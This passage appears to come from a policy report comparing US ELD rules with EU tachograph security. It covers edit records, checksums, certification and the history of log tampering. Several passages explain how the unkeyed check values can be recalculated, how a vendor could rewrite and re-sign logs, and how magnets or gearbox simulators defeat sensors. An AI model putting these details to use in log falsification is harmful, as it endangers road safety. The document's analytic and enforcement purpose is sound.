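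An edit must never overwrite the original. FMCSA's *Functional Requirements*, which reproduces this part of the standard, gives every entry one code for its status and another for its origin. Suppose a driver goes to bed at 10 p.m., forgets to change their duty status and corrects it in the morning. The old entry changes from status 1 (active) to status 2 (inactive, changed). The new one gets status 1 and origin 2, because the driver made it. A carrier's proposed edit has origin 3 and starts with status 3 (change requested), which becomes 1 if the driver accepts it and 4 if they reject it. The file inspectors receive contains entries of every status, so they can compare the original with the correction.

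The ELD also numbers its entries consecutively, no matter who is logged in. A missing number would show that someone had deleted an entry, unless they also renumbered the rest.

### Malfunction and diagnostic codes

An ELD must monitor itself for faults and record a code when it finds one. The code is a number for a "data diagnostic event", which is an inconsistency that the driver can often resolve, and a letter for a malfunction, which affects the whole device.

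| What the ELD monitors | Diagnostic event | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1: the ELD was not on when it should have been | P: at least 30 minutes of driving missing in 24 hours |
| Link to the engine | 2: no fresh data within 5 seconds of the need | E: link lost for more than 30 minutes in 24 hours |
| Clock | None | T: more than 10 minutes from universal time |
| Position | 3: location missing from an entry | L: more than 60 minutes in 24 hours without a valid position |
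| Stored data | 3: another required field missing | R: entries cannot be recorded, kept or retrieved |
| File transfer | 4: a routine check failed | S: the next three checks failed too |
| Unidentified driving | 5: more than 30 minutes in 24 hours | None |
| Other faults | 6 | O |

These codes reveal crude interference. If a driver unplugs the ELD from the engine for 20 minutes a day, the ELD records diagnostic events but no malfunction. If the total exceeds 30 minutes in a day, it records a malfunction and shows a warning light to every driver who uses it. Nobody can edit either code through the ELD's normal controls.

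After a malfunction, the driver must notify the carrier in writing within 24 hours and keep a paper log until the device works again. The driver must also reconstruct the records for the current day and the previous seven days on paper, unless they are still available. The carrier has eight days to fix the fault and can ask FMCSA for more time. A driver who wanted to return to paper logs could therefore benefit from a broken ELD, but only temporarily and with the fault on record.

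A more basic limit of the self-monitoring is that the vendor writes the software for it. If a vendor left out a test or set its threshold too high, the ELD would report no fault.

### The check values

FMCSA requires three kinds of check value to show whether someone has changed the data. The ELD calculates one for each change of duty status and certain other entries when it records them. When it produces a file for an inspector or the carrier, it calculates another for each line and one for the whole file. Software that reads the file can repeat the calculations and compare the results.

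For an entry, the ELD proceeds as follows:

1. It converts every character in ten fields to a number and adds the numbers up. Digits keep their own value, capital letters run from 17 for A to 42 for Z, and small letters from 49 for a to 74 for z. Everything else, such as a decimal point or minus sign, counts as 0.
2. It writes the total in binary and keeps only the last eight bits.
3. It rotates these bits three places to the left, so that bits that drop off the left end reappear on the right.
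4. It combines the result with the fixed pattern 11000011 by XOR, which again gives 1 wherever two bits differ.

Some of the standard's sample field values can be combined into an entry for a driver who starts driving. The vehicle number in this entry is the carrier's own number for the truck, a practice FMCSA (2016) said it meant to allow.

| Field | Value | Sum of characters |
|---|---|---|
| Event type (change of duty status) | 1 | 1 |
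| Event code (driving) | 3 | 3 |
| Date (28 December 2015) | 122815 | 19 |
| Time (15:15:22) | 151522 | 16 |
| Miles since engine start | 422 | 8 |
| Engine hours since start | 9.9 | 18 |
| Latitude | 38.89 | 28 |
| Longitude | -77.03 | 17 |
| Vehicle number | 123 | 6 |
| Username | smithj | 367 |
| Total | | 483 |

In binary, 483 is 111100011, and its last eight bits are 11100011. Rotating them three places to the left gives 00011111, and XORing that with 11000011 gives 11011100. The ELD stores this number in hexadecimal (base 16), as the two characters DC.

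The line check works the same way but covers all the characters in the line and uses the pattern 10010110. For the file check, the ELD adds up the line check values, keeps the last 16 bits, rotates each half by three places and combines the result with a 16-bit pattern.

If a faulty connection turned a single 3 into a 7, the total would change and the check would fail. But the calculation ignores the order of the characters. If the driver in the example had started at 12:15:52, the check value would still be DC, because the digits would still add up to 16. Someone could therefore change a start time from 12:15:52 to 15:15:22, almost three hours later, without changing the entry's check value. The line and file checks would not detect the change either, because they rely on the same kind of sum. The hourly entries made at about 13:15 and 14:15 would still contradict the new time, so a forger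 would also have to alter or remove them.

A more careful forger could recalculate all three values instead of relying on such coincidences. The calculation uses no secret key, and FMCSA has published every step and every fixed pattern, so anyone who can change the file can recalculate the values in a fraction of a second, and the file will pass. FMCSA calls the values "standard security measures" and says they are meant to identify inappropriate modifications. In practice, they can reveal accidental damage and careless edits, but not changes by a vendor or carrier that recalculates them.

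### Certificates on the file

ELDs use secret keys when they send files to inspectors. A vendor that offers transfer over the internet must obtain a pair of keys and give FMCSA the public one when it registers. In a web transfer, the ELD sends the data file and a certificate to FMCSA's server. According to FMCSA, the server looks up the device in the list of registered ELDs and then checks the file for errors. If the server finds no serious errors, the inspector can open the file.

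When an ELD sends its file by email, it encrypts the file with FMCSA's public key so that only the agency can read it. Encryption does not show who sent the file, because the agency gives the same public key to all registered vendors. FMCSA's *ELD Data Transfer Requirements* also provides for a signature with the vendor's private key, which the agency checks against its registration database.

Each file also contains an "authentication value", meant to show that the file came from a genuine ELD. The vendor designs the procedure and tells FMCSA how to check the result. FMCSA's *What is an authentication value?* (2017) suggests signing the whole file, or "as little as a few fields", with one of the vendor's registered certificates. Including the ELD's registration ID is enough to identify the device.

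A signature that covered only the registration ID would give little protection, because FMCSA assigns the ID to the vendor and all the vendor's devices share it. A forger could copy the signature from one of the vendor's genuine files into a false one, and it would still be valid. If the vendor signed the whole file, nobody without the private key could change it afterwards without being detected.

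Even then, the signature would protect the file only after signing. A valid signature is good evidence that the file came from a system with access to a registered vendor's key. It does not show that the engine data was genuine, that the right person was logged in, or that the entries had not been changed between recording and signing. An EU tachograph's signature has the same limit, but the tachograph stores its data in independently tested hardware until it is downloaded.

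### Who has to be trusted

The US standard does not require seals or approved workshops. The carrier only has to calibrate the ELD as the vendor specifies. Much of the system can also be outside the truck, whereas in the EU system the trusted parts, from the sealed motion sensor to the driver's card, travel with the truck. FMCSA counts a central support system run by the vendor or the carrier as part of the ELD if it stores or manages the records. FMCSA also lists a technical question about "server-based events", such as edits and the assignment of unidentified driving.

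A US vendor obtains its own keys and the carrier creates the drivers' accounts, whereas in the EU public authorities certify the keys and issue the driver cards. The US thus avoids the cost of card offices and a root authority. But the US standard does not require each device to have its own key or to store it in secure hardware. If a vendor used one key for all its devices, anyone who stole it could sign false files for any of the vendor's customers.

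The most important difference from the European system is that a US vendor that stores its customers' logs may be able to replace them with altered ones. It could delete three hours of driving from an old log, renumber the entries, recalculate the check values and sign the new file with its own registered key. The new file would pass the cryptographic checks on FMCSA's server. A European company cannot alter the tachograph downloads on its servers unnoticed, because the private keys remain in the vehicle units and cards.

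Carriers must not alter or erase the original data, or permit anyone else to, and the ELD itself must not allow it, so a vendor whose device did would be breaking the rules. FMCSA's *Technical FAQ's* (2018) adds that an ELD must be able to keep both edited and original records for at least six months. When it issued the rule, FMCSA stated that the original record "cannot be changed", but that is true only if the vendor's software works as the agency requires, and nothing in the file proves that it does.

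An inspector who suspects a rewritten log needs evidence from outside the vendor's system. The truck's odometer may show more miles than the log, and a fuel receipt may show that the driver was in a different state from the one logged. If an inspector received a file for the same days at an earlier stop, the current inspector can compare the two versions. But an ELD has to send its records only on request, so for most trips there may be no earlier copy outside the vendor's and carrier's control.

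## Who checks a device before it is sold?

In the United States, vendors of electronic logging devices (ELDs) declare that their own software keeps accurate logs. The EU's 2014 tachograph regulation requires manufacturers to obtain three certificates from outside bodies before a national authority may grant type approval.

### The three European certificates

| Certificate | Who issues it | What it confirms |
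|---|---|---|
| Security | A certification body that the Commission recognises | The device resists the attacks in its security specification |
| Functional | The national type-approval authority | The device does its job and meets the physical and electrical standards |
| Interoperability | One laboratory under the Commission's authority | The device works with other makers' tachographs and cards |

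The functional tests are the closest to ordinary product testing and check, for example, how accurately a vehicle unit measures speed and whether it withstands heat and electrical interference. Interoperability tests are needed because a Polish driver's card has to work in a French vehicle unit. The Joint Research Centre, which also runs the root authority, carries out the interoperability tests, normally only after a model has its other two certificates. These tests do not cover every truck, which may be why some version 2 units failed to communicate with the vehicles they were installed in.

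The checks continue after type approval. A manufacturer must notify the authority before it changes the software or hardware of an approved model. The 2014 regulation also requires new security tests at least every two years, to see whether people with publicly available knowledge could exploit any known weakness. If they could, the manufacturer may not put the device on the market.

### How a laboratory tested one motion sensor

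The security certificate follows an evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of IT products. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which lists the threats to the product, the protections against them and the assumptions about how people will use it. A licensed laboratory then examines the design and tries to break the product, while a certification body supervises the laboratory. For example, *Certification Report Lesikar TACH 2* (2016) covers a motion sensor that the Czech manufacturer Lesikar makes for first-generation digital tachographs. The Swedish firm Combitech evaluated the sensor, and CSEC, Sweden's certification body for IT security, issued the report.

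The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, which describe how thorough an evaluation is. Combitech evaluated the sensor at the fourth, EAL4, the lowest at which the laboratory examines part of the source code. The evaluation went beyond EAL4 by requiring more detailed testing of the parts that enforce security and by requiring the sensor to resist attackers of "moderate" potential (AVA_VAN.4). This rating depends on the attackers' skill, time, equipment and knowledge of the product.

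Lesikar's security target lists eleven threats. Users might try to:

- use functions not allowed to them
- modify the hardware
- modify the software
- modify the stored data
- add, delete or replay motion data
- obtain the secret keys
- interfere with the power supply
- attack the sensor with heat, light, chemicals or electromagnetic radiation
- deceive it with a magnet
- unscrew it from the gearbox

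The eleventh threat is an ordinary fault that leaves the sensor in an insecure state.

The sensor contains two magnetic detectors, so that at least one should keep working if somebody holds a magnet to it. After 20 failed attempts to authenticate, it records an error and stops responding until its authorised vehicle unit is connected. If it finds a fault in its own software or data, it stops sending encrypted messages but continues to send pulses, which the vehicle unit would be unable to verify.

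Combitech repeated a sample of Lesikar's tests, including pairing and all the tests of the security functions, and then attacked the sensor. Its testers flooded the sensor with messages, sent malformed ones and inserted themselves into the connection between the sensor and the vehicle unit. They also lowered the voltage, applied a 300-millitesla magnet and measured the power consumption to look for patterns that might reveal a key. They found no vulnerabilities. They did most of this work at Lesikar's site in Tábor and took the power measurements at Combitech's laboratory in Växjö.

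Lesikar also sponsored the evaluation, so the laboratory, Combitech, was working for the company whose product it judged. As a safeguard, a certifier from CSEC reviewed every version of the evaluation reports. Combitech also needed a licence and accreditation to do this work, and if it lost them it could lose business well beyond tachographs.

The result is strong but limited evidence about the sensor. CSEC describes the sensor as immune to outside magnetic fields, but the test supports this only up to the strength of the magnet used. Lesikar's security target also allows for attackers of up to "high" potential, which is more than AVA_VAN.4 covers. The Commission has since required the next level, AVA_VAN.5, for smart tachographs, and that level does cover attackers of "high" potential.

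Combitech did not rate the strength of the encryption either, because EU law prescribed the algorithms Lesikar had to use. The sensor could therefore pass every test even though its first-generation cryptography was ageing.

The certificate applies only to one version of the hardware and one of the software. CSEC recommends regular reassessment, since attack methods improve.

### Workshops, seals and inspections

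The certificate also depends on four assumptions about conditions outside the laboratory. Member states must approve and regularly check the workshops. Workshops must inspect and recalibrate the equipment periodically. Enforcement officers must carry out regular and random checks, including security audits. The seal between the sensor and the gearbox must be impossible to break and reattach without leaving visible signs.

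The 2014 regulation is meant to make these assumptions true. Only approved fitters, workshops and vehicle manufacturers may install or repair a tachograph, and they must put their own mark on the seals. National authorities must audit each workshop's procedures at least every two years and carry out unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops each year. If an authority chose 10% at random each year, a workshop would have a 59% chance of going five years without an unannounced audit. A dishonest fitter might accept that risk, although roadside checks can also expose bad work.

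At the two-yearly inspection, the workshop checks that the tachograph works correctly, that the seals are intact and that nobody has attached a manipulation device. It also measures the tyres, because worn or different tyres would make the calibration inaccurate. The carrier pays for the inspection and can choose another workshop next time, which gives the workshop a reason to be lenient. The regulation therefore requires member states to prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and carriers, and to take additional measures where the risk is serious.

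Only a handful of companies, among them VDO and Stoneridge, make certified vehicle units for the European market. The cost of certification is one likely reason, but a manufacturer also needs a network of workshops that can install and calibrate its product.

### How a US vendor certifies its own device

American carriers may use only ELDs on FMCSA's registered list, but vendors can get a device listed without an outside test. *ELD Registration and Certification*, part of FMCSA's technical standard, requires the vendor to register online and certify each model and version. The vendor must provide its company and contact details, the product's name, model number and software version, a picture and a user manual. It must also explain how the device transfers data, how FMCSA can check the authentication value in the device's files, and how the vendor tested the product.

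FMCSA published a test plan that vendors could use to check their devices, but they were free to use their own methods. FreightWaves' *Inside DOT's New ELD Approval Overhaul, What Changed and Why It Matters* describes a system with no independent testing, government field trials or third-party verification before sale. According to *FMCSA Set to Strengthen ELD Certification Process*, an alert from the US law firm Amundsen Davis, FMCSA states on its list of devices that it does not endorse any of them. But carriers have to choose from that list, so they could easily take a listing as a sign that somebody had tested the device.

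Because registration was easy, the list of devices grew very long. *The perils of ‘white label’ ELDs and how to reduce cheating*, an article on the trade site trucknews.com, says there were about seven leading providers when FMCSA was finalising the mandate, and that more than 1,000 devices were later registered. By July 2026, after some removals, 955 remained, according to Land Line's *Can FMCSA actually fix the ELD system?* (2026).

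Some of these 955 ELDs are "white-label" products, meaning one developer's device or software sold under several brand names. Wilkens (2026) reports in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* that researchers at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA), a carriers' association that studies truck cybersecurity, think dozens of registered ELDs may run on shared software platforms. A flaw in one platform could then affect devices sold under many names, and FMCSA would not necessarily know which ones.

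### Why the US chose self-certification

Congress had ordered FMCSA in 2012 to set criteria and a process for certifying ELDs, but had not required outside testers. Self-certification was cheap for vendors and let new companies enter the market quickly. It was also familiar, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. Carriers had to have devices within two years of the 2015 rule. Accrediting laboratories and then testing each vendor's device might have left too few approved products by that deadline.

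The agency relied on being able to remove bad devices later, but it had limited means of finding them. The Truckers Report, a news site for drivers, says that Mullen, an earlier head of FMCSA, remarked that the agency lacked the technical capability to identify which models had problems. Mullen hoped that vendors and carriers would report offenders. Some would, since honest vendors lose customers to those that help drivers cheat, but a carrier that had bought a device because it allowed cheating would have no reason to report it.

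Others had recommended third-party certification before the mandate took effect, according to the trucknews.com article. Some vendors paid for outside testing voluntarily. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported at the time that PIT Group, a testing organisation, had verified the ELD of the New Zealand company ERoad. PIT's director, Yves Provencher, argued that verification would set such suppliers apart from the growing number that certified themselves. Provencher was selling the service, but ERoad's decision shows that at least one vendor thought an independent test was worth the price.

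The magazine also warned that a carrier whose device turned out not to comply could keep paper logs for only eight days, which was little time to find and install another. Self-certification made ELDs cheaper to bring to market, but carriers that bought a noncompliant device in good faith bore some of the cost.

### What security researchers found

IOActive, a security company, examined three self-certified ELDs in 2017 and concluded that the vendors had generally failed to follow good security practice. NMFTA described the results in material that Representative Brian Babin's office published, and repeated them in a later bulletin (NMFTA, 2022). The vendors had shipped the devices with debugging functions still switched on, which developers use to inspect and control a device from within. The researchers could easily obtain the firmware, the device's built-in software, and found that it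 used programming functions that secure-coding rules ban. The devices also lacked secure boot, a start-up check that the firmware is the manufacturer's own, and did not encrypt their communications.

Three devices are too few to estimate how many of the hundreds on the list had the same faults. But the study shows that a device with these faults could get onto the list, because nothing in the registration process would have found them. A test like Combitech's looks for this kind of weakness.

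A vendor could follow FMCSA's whole test plan and still sell an insecure ELD. IOActive noticed that the plan's quality assurance section still contained the placeholder "Insert the Quality Assurance program here." NMFTA searched the plan for guidance on the cybersecurity of the devices themselves and found only two passages, both about encrypting a device's communication with FMCSA.

In July 2020 the FBI warned companies that the ELD mandate contained no cybersecurity requirements for vendors and did not require third-party testing before self-certification (FBI, 2020). Two months earlier, FMCSA had published best practices on what carriers should consider when buying a device and what tests suppliers could expect from them. The FBI suggested that carriers ask suppliers, for example, whether the device had been penetration-tested and had secure boot.

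This advice is sensible for a large carrier with its own IT staff. A driver who owns one truck can ask the questions but has few ways to check the answers. The FBI also focused mainly on outsiders who might use an ELD to break into a company's systems. Carriers have good reason to prevent such break-ins, but a carrier that wants false logs will not ask its supplier to make logs harder to falsify.

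### The vetting process of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, FMCSA announced what it called "a complete overhaul" of its vetting. The trucking news site CDLLife lists the steps. The agency first verifies the vendor's contact information, the technical specifications and the images of the device. It then checks for fraud by comparing the application with its lists of active, inactive and revoked devices and with other pending applications. Finally, it approves the application, requests more information, sends it for further internal review, or denies it.

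FMCSA acknowledged that the old system had made it easier to register non-compliant devices or re-register revoked ones. Meiborg, a critic of dishonest ELD providers quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking, had said that after a revocation, the provider would copy its code and start a new company the following week. The Trucking Association Executives Council, which represents the heads of state and industry associations, called this a "re-certification loophole" in a report published on the same day as FMCSA's announcement, according to *FMCSA outlines new plan to stop ELD cheating*.

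The cross-check should stop offenders who reuse a telephone number, a photograph or a manual. It is less likely to stop a vendor that registers a new company, redesigns the screens and takes new pictures. Someone would have to examine the software to discover that two products share it, and FMCSA announced no such step. It also did not announce that anyone would install the device in a truck, drive it and compare the log with the journey.

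The new process checks applications better, but it does not test devices independently. Vendors still certify their own products, as Trucksafe, a compliance consultancy, points out. A vendor could submit an application that is complete, original and accurate in every detail FMCSA verifies, and still keep a hidden way for its staff to rewrite logs. By the time of the announcement, CVSA had already found cases in which ELD providers edited logs themselves.

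It is unclear how long self-certification will last. Overdrive's *'White label' ELD cheater network uncovered in NMFTA research* reports that FMCSA's head, Derek Barrs, vowed to end it. But in July 2026 Land Line wrote that the agency had not said whether it would end self-certification completely or how the new vetting would work.

### Canada's outside testers

Canada also requires ELDs, but vendors there may not certify their own devices. Transport Canada, the federal transport department, requires a third-party body to test and certify both the hardware and the software, including smartphone apps. It accredits these bodies with the help of the Standards Council of Canada, the national accreditation organisation. One accredited body, CSA Group, explains in *Electronic Logging Device (ELD) Certification Program* that it evaluates devices against a national technical standard and follows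 Transport Canada's published test procedures. Canadian certifiers must use these procedures, whereas American vendors may choose their own tests.

Canada, like Europe, relies on outside testers, but it does not require a sealed sensor or an approved workshop for an ELD. The certifier mainly confirms that the device meets the technical standard, and a product could pass without undergoing the kind of attacks that Combitech tried on the motion sensor.

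There is little evidence on how well the Canadian system works. Joe Ohr of NMFTA told Overdrive that Canada does not have the same problem with "chameleon" ELDs, which return under new names after being revoked. This is plausible, because a certifier that tests the software has a good chance of recognising it under another brand. But Ohr gave no figures and was arguing for a similar reform in the United States. Even if he is right, Canadian logs may be no more honest, since drivers can falsify logs on a compliant device.

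Canada's experience suggests that certification takes time. Its mandate took effect in June 2021, when carriers still had few certified devices to choose from, and full enforcement began only in January 2023. The pandemic also contributed to the delay. Unlike Canada, the United States would start with hundreds of models already in use, and it would have to decide whether carriers could keep them while testers checked them.

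### The trucking associations' proposals

The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents carriers, and CVSA had both called for third-party certification before the vetting changed, and Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* lists them among the groups that lobbied for it. In November 2026, days after FMCSA had removed 133 devices from its list, ATA published a detailed plan, "The Road to ELD Certification". AiSeek's *ATA proposes six steps after FMCSA revokes authorization for 133 ELDs* (2026), a digest of reporting by FreightWaves and Transport Topics, describes its six recommendations:

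1. Independent organisations should certify ELDs. FMCSA would pay for a system to accredit them and would keep responsibility for technical matters and enforcement.
2. Software should screen log files for signs of fraud, such as file numbers out of sequence, impossible distances or altered driver details, and a person should review every file it flags.
3. FMCSA should strengthen its investigations of fraud.
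4. Companies that register ELDs should prove that they have a presence in the United States, so that FMCSA and the police can hold them to account.
5. Vendors should have to keep their devices compliant after certification, for as long as the devices are in use.
6. FMCSA should update the technical requirements regularly.

*How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that ATA believes FMCSA could carry out three of the six proposals fairly quickly without new regulations. Screening log files is probably one of the three, because ELDs already send these files to FMCSA's server during roadside inspections. Screening would also catch some fraud that certification cannot, since a vendor might submit compliant software for testing and change it later. But the server receives only the files that inspectors request, and a vendor that knew the screening rules could produce false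 logs that pass them.

The fifth recommendation concerns software updates made after a device is certified. ELD vendors can update an app overnight, so a certificate for last year's version is weak evidence about the one a driver is using today. Europe requires notice before any change and new security tests at least every two years. If the United States adopted equally strict rules, vendors would have to release updates more slowly, which could delay security fixes as well as new features.

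Independent certification is the recommendation most likely to take years. ATA suggests building on a 2022 notice in which FMCSA asked for early comments on changing the ELD rules. The next step would be a formal proposal, which could also show whether any organisations want to become accreditation providers. After a final rule, vendors would need time to have their products tested. The original mandate took more than three years to go from Congress to a final rule, and another two to take effect.

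### Cost and delay

Testing costs matter most to small vendors. If certifying a model cost $50,000, a vendor with 50,000 trucks on its system would pay $1 per truck, while one with 500 trucks would pay $100. Many small vendors would probably leave the market or sell a certified product under their own brand. Trucksafe expects third-party certification to limit the choice of devices and possibly affect prices. A shorter list of devices would also be easier to police, so losing some vendors might be part of the benefit.

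FMCSA, by contrast, has argued that a weak check at the start is expensive later. It justified the 2025 vetting partly by the "costly, inconvenient replacements" that carriers had to buy after repeated revocations. The same argument supports independent testing, which should prevent more of these replacements than a review of documents would. But the agency would need money for the accreditation that ATA's plan asks it to provide.

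Independent drivers would probably pay somewhat more for a certified ELD, but under the present system they may have to buy a replacement if FMCSA revokes their device. Land Line, the magazine of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, noted in July 2026 that FMCSA had not disclosed exactly why it had revoked the latest ten devices. Without knowing the reasons, a driver choosing a replacement cannot tell whether another product on the list has the same defect.

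## How have EU tachographs been tampered with, and how did the design change?

In 1998, while the EU was still designing the digital tachograph, the British transport department hired Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, to work out what would go wrong with it. In *On the Security of Digital Tachographs*, he predicted that the new device would leave the most common frauds untouched and add new ones, mainly a trade in forged cards. His warnings about sensors and workshops proved largely right, but few forged cards appeared.

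### Cheating with paper discs

Anderson started from a government survey of 1,060 British convictions for tachograph offences, nearly 70% of which involved no tampering with the equipment. One common trick was "ghosting". The drive from Dundee to Southampton takes about ten hours, too long for one driver to do every day. Two drivers would set off from opposite ends, swap trucks halfway at Penrith, put in fresh discs and drive home. Each could then show an inspector a set of discs implying that the driver spent every other night in Penrith.

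About a quarter of the drivers' convictions were for interfering with the sensor, its cable or its power supply. Only six of the 1,060 convictions involved an "interruptor", a device hidden in the cable that let the driver lower the recorded speed by remote control. Anderson thought interruptors were much more common, because police had great difficulty finding them.

An earlier switch from rotating mechanical cables to electrical pulses had already made tampering easier. Convictions for tampering with the supply rose tenfold when manufacturers made that change.

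### Forged cards and borrowed cards

Anderson expected ghosting to continue after digital tachographs arrived. A carrier could run one analogue truck and one digital one, so that each driver had a disc for half the journey and a card for the other half. In *Monitoring and Metering*, a textbook chapter that returns to the predictions, Anderson (2020) says this fear was well-founded, since the changeover took well over a decade. He also notes that digital devices had reached 20% of the fleet by 2008, somewhat more than expected, and suggests that some carriers bought them early because they were easier to cheat. That inference is weak, because the trade magazine Commercial Motor reported in March 2008 that a number of operators had instead bought analogue trucks just before the deadline.

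Anderson's prediction about forgery concerned a prototype whose cards all held the same secrets. He expected criminals to extract these secrets and sell copied cards at ferry terminals and transport cafes, as pirates sold pay-TV cards. In the final design, each card has its own private key, so breaking one driver card does not let anyone forge others. Anderson had recommended cards capable of this kind of cryptography. The 2020 chapter describes no trade in forged cards.

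According to *Monitoring and Metering*, drivers instead borrow genuine cards from friends who seldom drive heavy trucks, or obtain a second card in another country where they also have an address. National authorities can check for duplicates through a messaging system called TACHOnet, but a driver who leaves out a middle name on one application may go undetected. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) found that Portugal and Denmark had not yet connected to the system, and that Lithuania answered fewer than 70% of requests. Sharing the data became compulsory in 2018.

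Anderson also foresaw that drivers would destroy cards to get rid of an awkward record. A driver may work for 15 days without a card while waiting for a new one. Static electricity ruins perhaps 1% of cards a year, so prosecutors can rarely prove that a driver destroyed one on purpose. The vehicle unit still keeps its own copy of the record.

### Workshops, calibration and software

In the 1990s, some fitters took bribes to attach seals so they would loosen instead of breaking. Others set tachographs to show about 90% of the true speed. Anderson warned that the digital design did nothing about the seals and called for a serious European effort to improve them. Thirteen years later, the European Commission found that seals still had no minimum standard, that some were easy to forge, and that anyone could buy fake ones online.

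In practice, the problem has been dishonest people using genuine workshop cards, rather than the forged cards Anderson also expected. A dishonest fitter could misuse the clock setting on an older vehicle unit to make several days of its records unreadable, even though the unit has no function for editing records. When countries chose workshops for the digital tachograph, they tried to exclude those with a history of fraud, around 30% of the analogue network according to the Commission's assessment. Britain checks fitters' criminal records, but *Monitoring and Metering* reports that owners of convicted firms set up new firms with nominee directors.

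An ordinary audit seldom exposes a false calibration, because the workshop follows the rules while the auditor is there. Dutch authorities use a better test, randomly sending the nearest inspector to a workshop straight after a calibration to have it repeated. If the two results differ, the workshop has to explain why.

The prediction about software is the hardest to check. Anderson thought that criminals would alter a tachograph's program, swap its circuit boards or build bogus units that looked normal but had extra features for the driver. Britain had tried to guard against this in law. According to Hansard (1998), the minister Glenda Jackson told Parliament that the government had secured an amendment requiring type approval to test the system's resistance to altered data, with testers who know current tampering techniques. Anderson's 2020 chapter gives no example of altered software or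 a bogus unit, but this is only mild reassurance, since a good fake would look like an ordinary tachograph to most inspectors.

### Why a magnet defeats encryption

Anderson's report correctly identified the sensor as a weak point but did not include magnets in its list of attacks. In March 2008, an adviser at Britain's Freight Transport Association knew of no pending court case about a manipulated digital tachograph, but British courts were hearing such cases within a year.

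Commercial Motor's *Tampering with evidence* (2010) describes two early cases. In January 2009, police in Cornwall ordered a Hungarian driver off the road for travelling at 80 miles an hour in a truck that a limiter should have held to 56. Examiners found that the driver had used a magnet, which had disabled both the tachograph and the limiter. The court sentenced the driver to 16 weeks in prison. In October, a Moldovan driver pleaded guilty in Rochdale after inspectors noticed that the tachograph had recorded the truck as stationary when it pulled into their check site. They found a magnet on the sensor.

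In these cases, the encryption worked, but the reading was already false before the sensor encrypted it. Suppose a truck produces 8,000 pulses per kilometre and travels 50 kilometres. The sensor should count 400,000 pulses, but a strong magnet keeps it from detecting the passing teeth, so it counts none. At the next check, the sensor's encrypted count matches the vehicle unit's because neither has changed, and the unit records the truck as stationary.

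The encrypted count stopped the old interruptor, which worked in the cable, so makers of such devices began tampering with the motion that the sensor measures. *Monitoring and Metering* describes a box that imitates a gearbox. The genuine sensor sits inside it and measures an artificial motion, which the driver can make slower than the real one or stop altogether. The vehicle unit then receives false pulses with valid encryption. In 2009 the EU banned devices that alter the data "prior to encryption" and required member states to check for them.

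Manufacturers and regulators disagreed about who was responsible for the digital tachograph's vulnerability to magnets. Sherrington (2010) wrote in *Fiddler on the hoof* that the Commission had insisted on designing the device itself and that its design had prevented manufacturers from eliminating magnetic interference. When asked whether anyone had known about the problem beforehand, a representative of the manufacturer VDO said only that the product followed the official specification. This was true, but the specification did not forbid a better sensor.

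### Resistant sensors and a second source of motion

The European Commission responded with *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009), which followed a Joint Research Centre report on attacks. From 1 October 2012, new motion sensors had to either have a sensing element that was protected from or immune to magnetic fields, or react to a disturbing field so that the vehicle unit recorded a fault. The requirement specifies no field strength.

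A resistant sensor does not help if someone unscrews it or puts it in a simulator, so the regulation also requires the vehicle unit to compare the sensor's data with at least one independent source of motion data. If the sensor shows zero speed while the other source shows movement for more than one uninterrupted minute, the unit records a "vehicle motion conflict". A truck at 80 kilometres an hour would cover about 1.3 kilometres in that minute, so a driver could not hide a useful journey without causing a conflict.

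A device that only lowered the recorded speed could still escape detection, because the regulation allows the unit to record a conflict when two speeds differ significantly for more than a minute but does not require it to. Conflicts can also occur without tampering. On a ferry, the truck's position changes while its wheels stand still, which is one reason a driver's entry for a ferry crossing is useful to an inspector.

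The vehicle unit stores the longest conflict from each of the last ten days that had one, and the five longest from the past year. It does not copy them to the driver card. This made the new evidence less useful at first, because officers in a hurry often checked only the card. Downloading a vehicle unit could take 15 to 60 minutes, according to the Commission's 2011 assessment, compared with one to five minutes for a card.

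Carriers could also keep any working digital tachograph installed before the new rules applied, so trucks with vulnerable sensors stayed on the road for years. The regulation left the choice of second source open, so the comparison could rely on another moving part of the same truck, which a determined cheat might also tamper with. For the smart tachograph, the 2016 rules made the satellite receiver the compulsory second source and allowed additional sources.

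### One detection rule and its false alarms

Version 2 of the smart tachograph also checks the sensor's own data for signs of tampering. The unit must record an event if the speed calculated from the sensor's pulses rises from 0 to more than 40 kilometres an hour within one second and then stays above 40 for at least three seconds. The manufacturer Stoneridge quotes this rule in *Service Information Letter 24_012* (2024), which it sent to its workshops.

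If a driver removes a magnet while travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, the unit records speeds of 0, 0, 80, 80, 80 and 80 in successive seconds and logs the event. No truck can accelerate this quickly, because even reaching 40 kilometres an hour in one second takes an acceleration greater than that of free fall. The three-second condition excludes momentary glitches, such as a single reading of 80 between zeros. The rule cannot detect a magnet removed while the truck is stationary, so detecting that requires the comparison with satellite data.

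The rule is sensible, but Stoneridge admitted in September 2024 that two software versions of its version 2 tachograph were logging false events. All the cases reported to the company so far came from this error, not from attempted tampering. Downloading data remotely while the truck was moving could contribute to the problem, so the company advised carriers to download when parked. It also advised them to have the wiring checked if the fault kept returning.

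Stoneridge asked the authorities not to punish drivers for these events and promised to correct the software. It had an obvious interest in protecting its customers, but an inspector could verify its explanation by checking the second-by-second speed record. If the record showed no jump, the alarm was false. That record covers only 24 hours, but the event stays in memory longer. In its letter, Stoneridge also offered a weaker test, which treats an event as false if it ended when the truck stopped. But by the company's own account, the unit keeps these events open until the next stop at the latest, so a real one might end in the same way.

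A false alarm of this kind delays an honest driver at the roadside and may lead to a fine. It also helps dishonest drivers, because inspectors who have seen many false events may start to ignore the code. So even a rule based on a physical impossibility needs field testing before authorities can safely use it to punish people.

### How common is tampering?

Estimates vary widely, mainly because they count different things.

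| Estimate | How it was made |
|---|---|
| 5–10% of British drivers cheat persistently and about half occasionally (Anderson, 1998) | The consensus of informed people in Britain |
| About 3% of vehicles checked in the EU in 2007–08 misused or manipulated a tachograph (European Commission) | Some 300,000 offences divided by nine million roadside checks |
| 10–20% of British roadside checks found fraud or manipulation (European Commission) | Informal information from two European associations of enforcement bodies |
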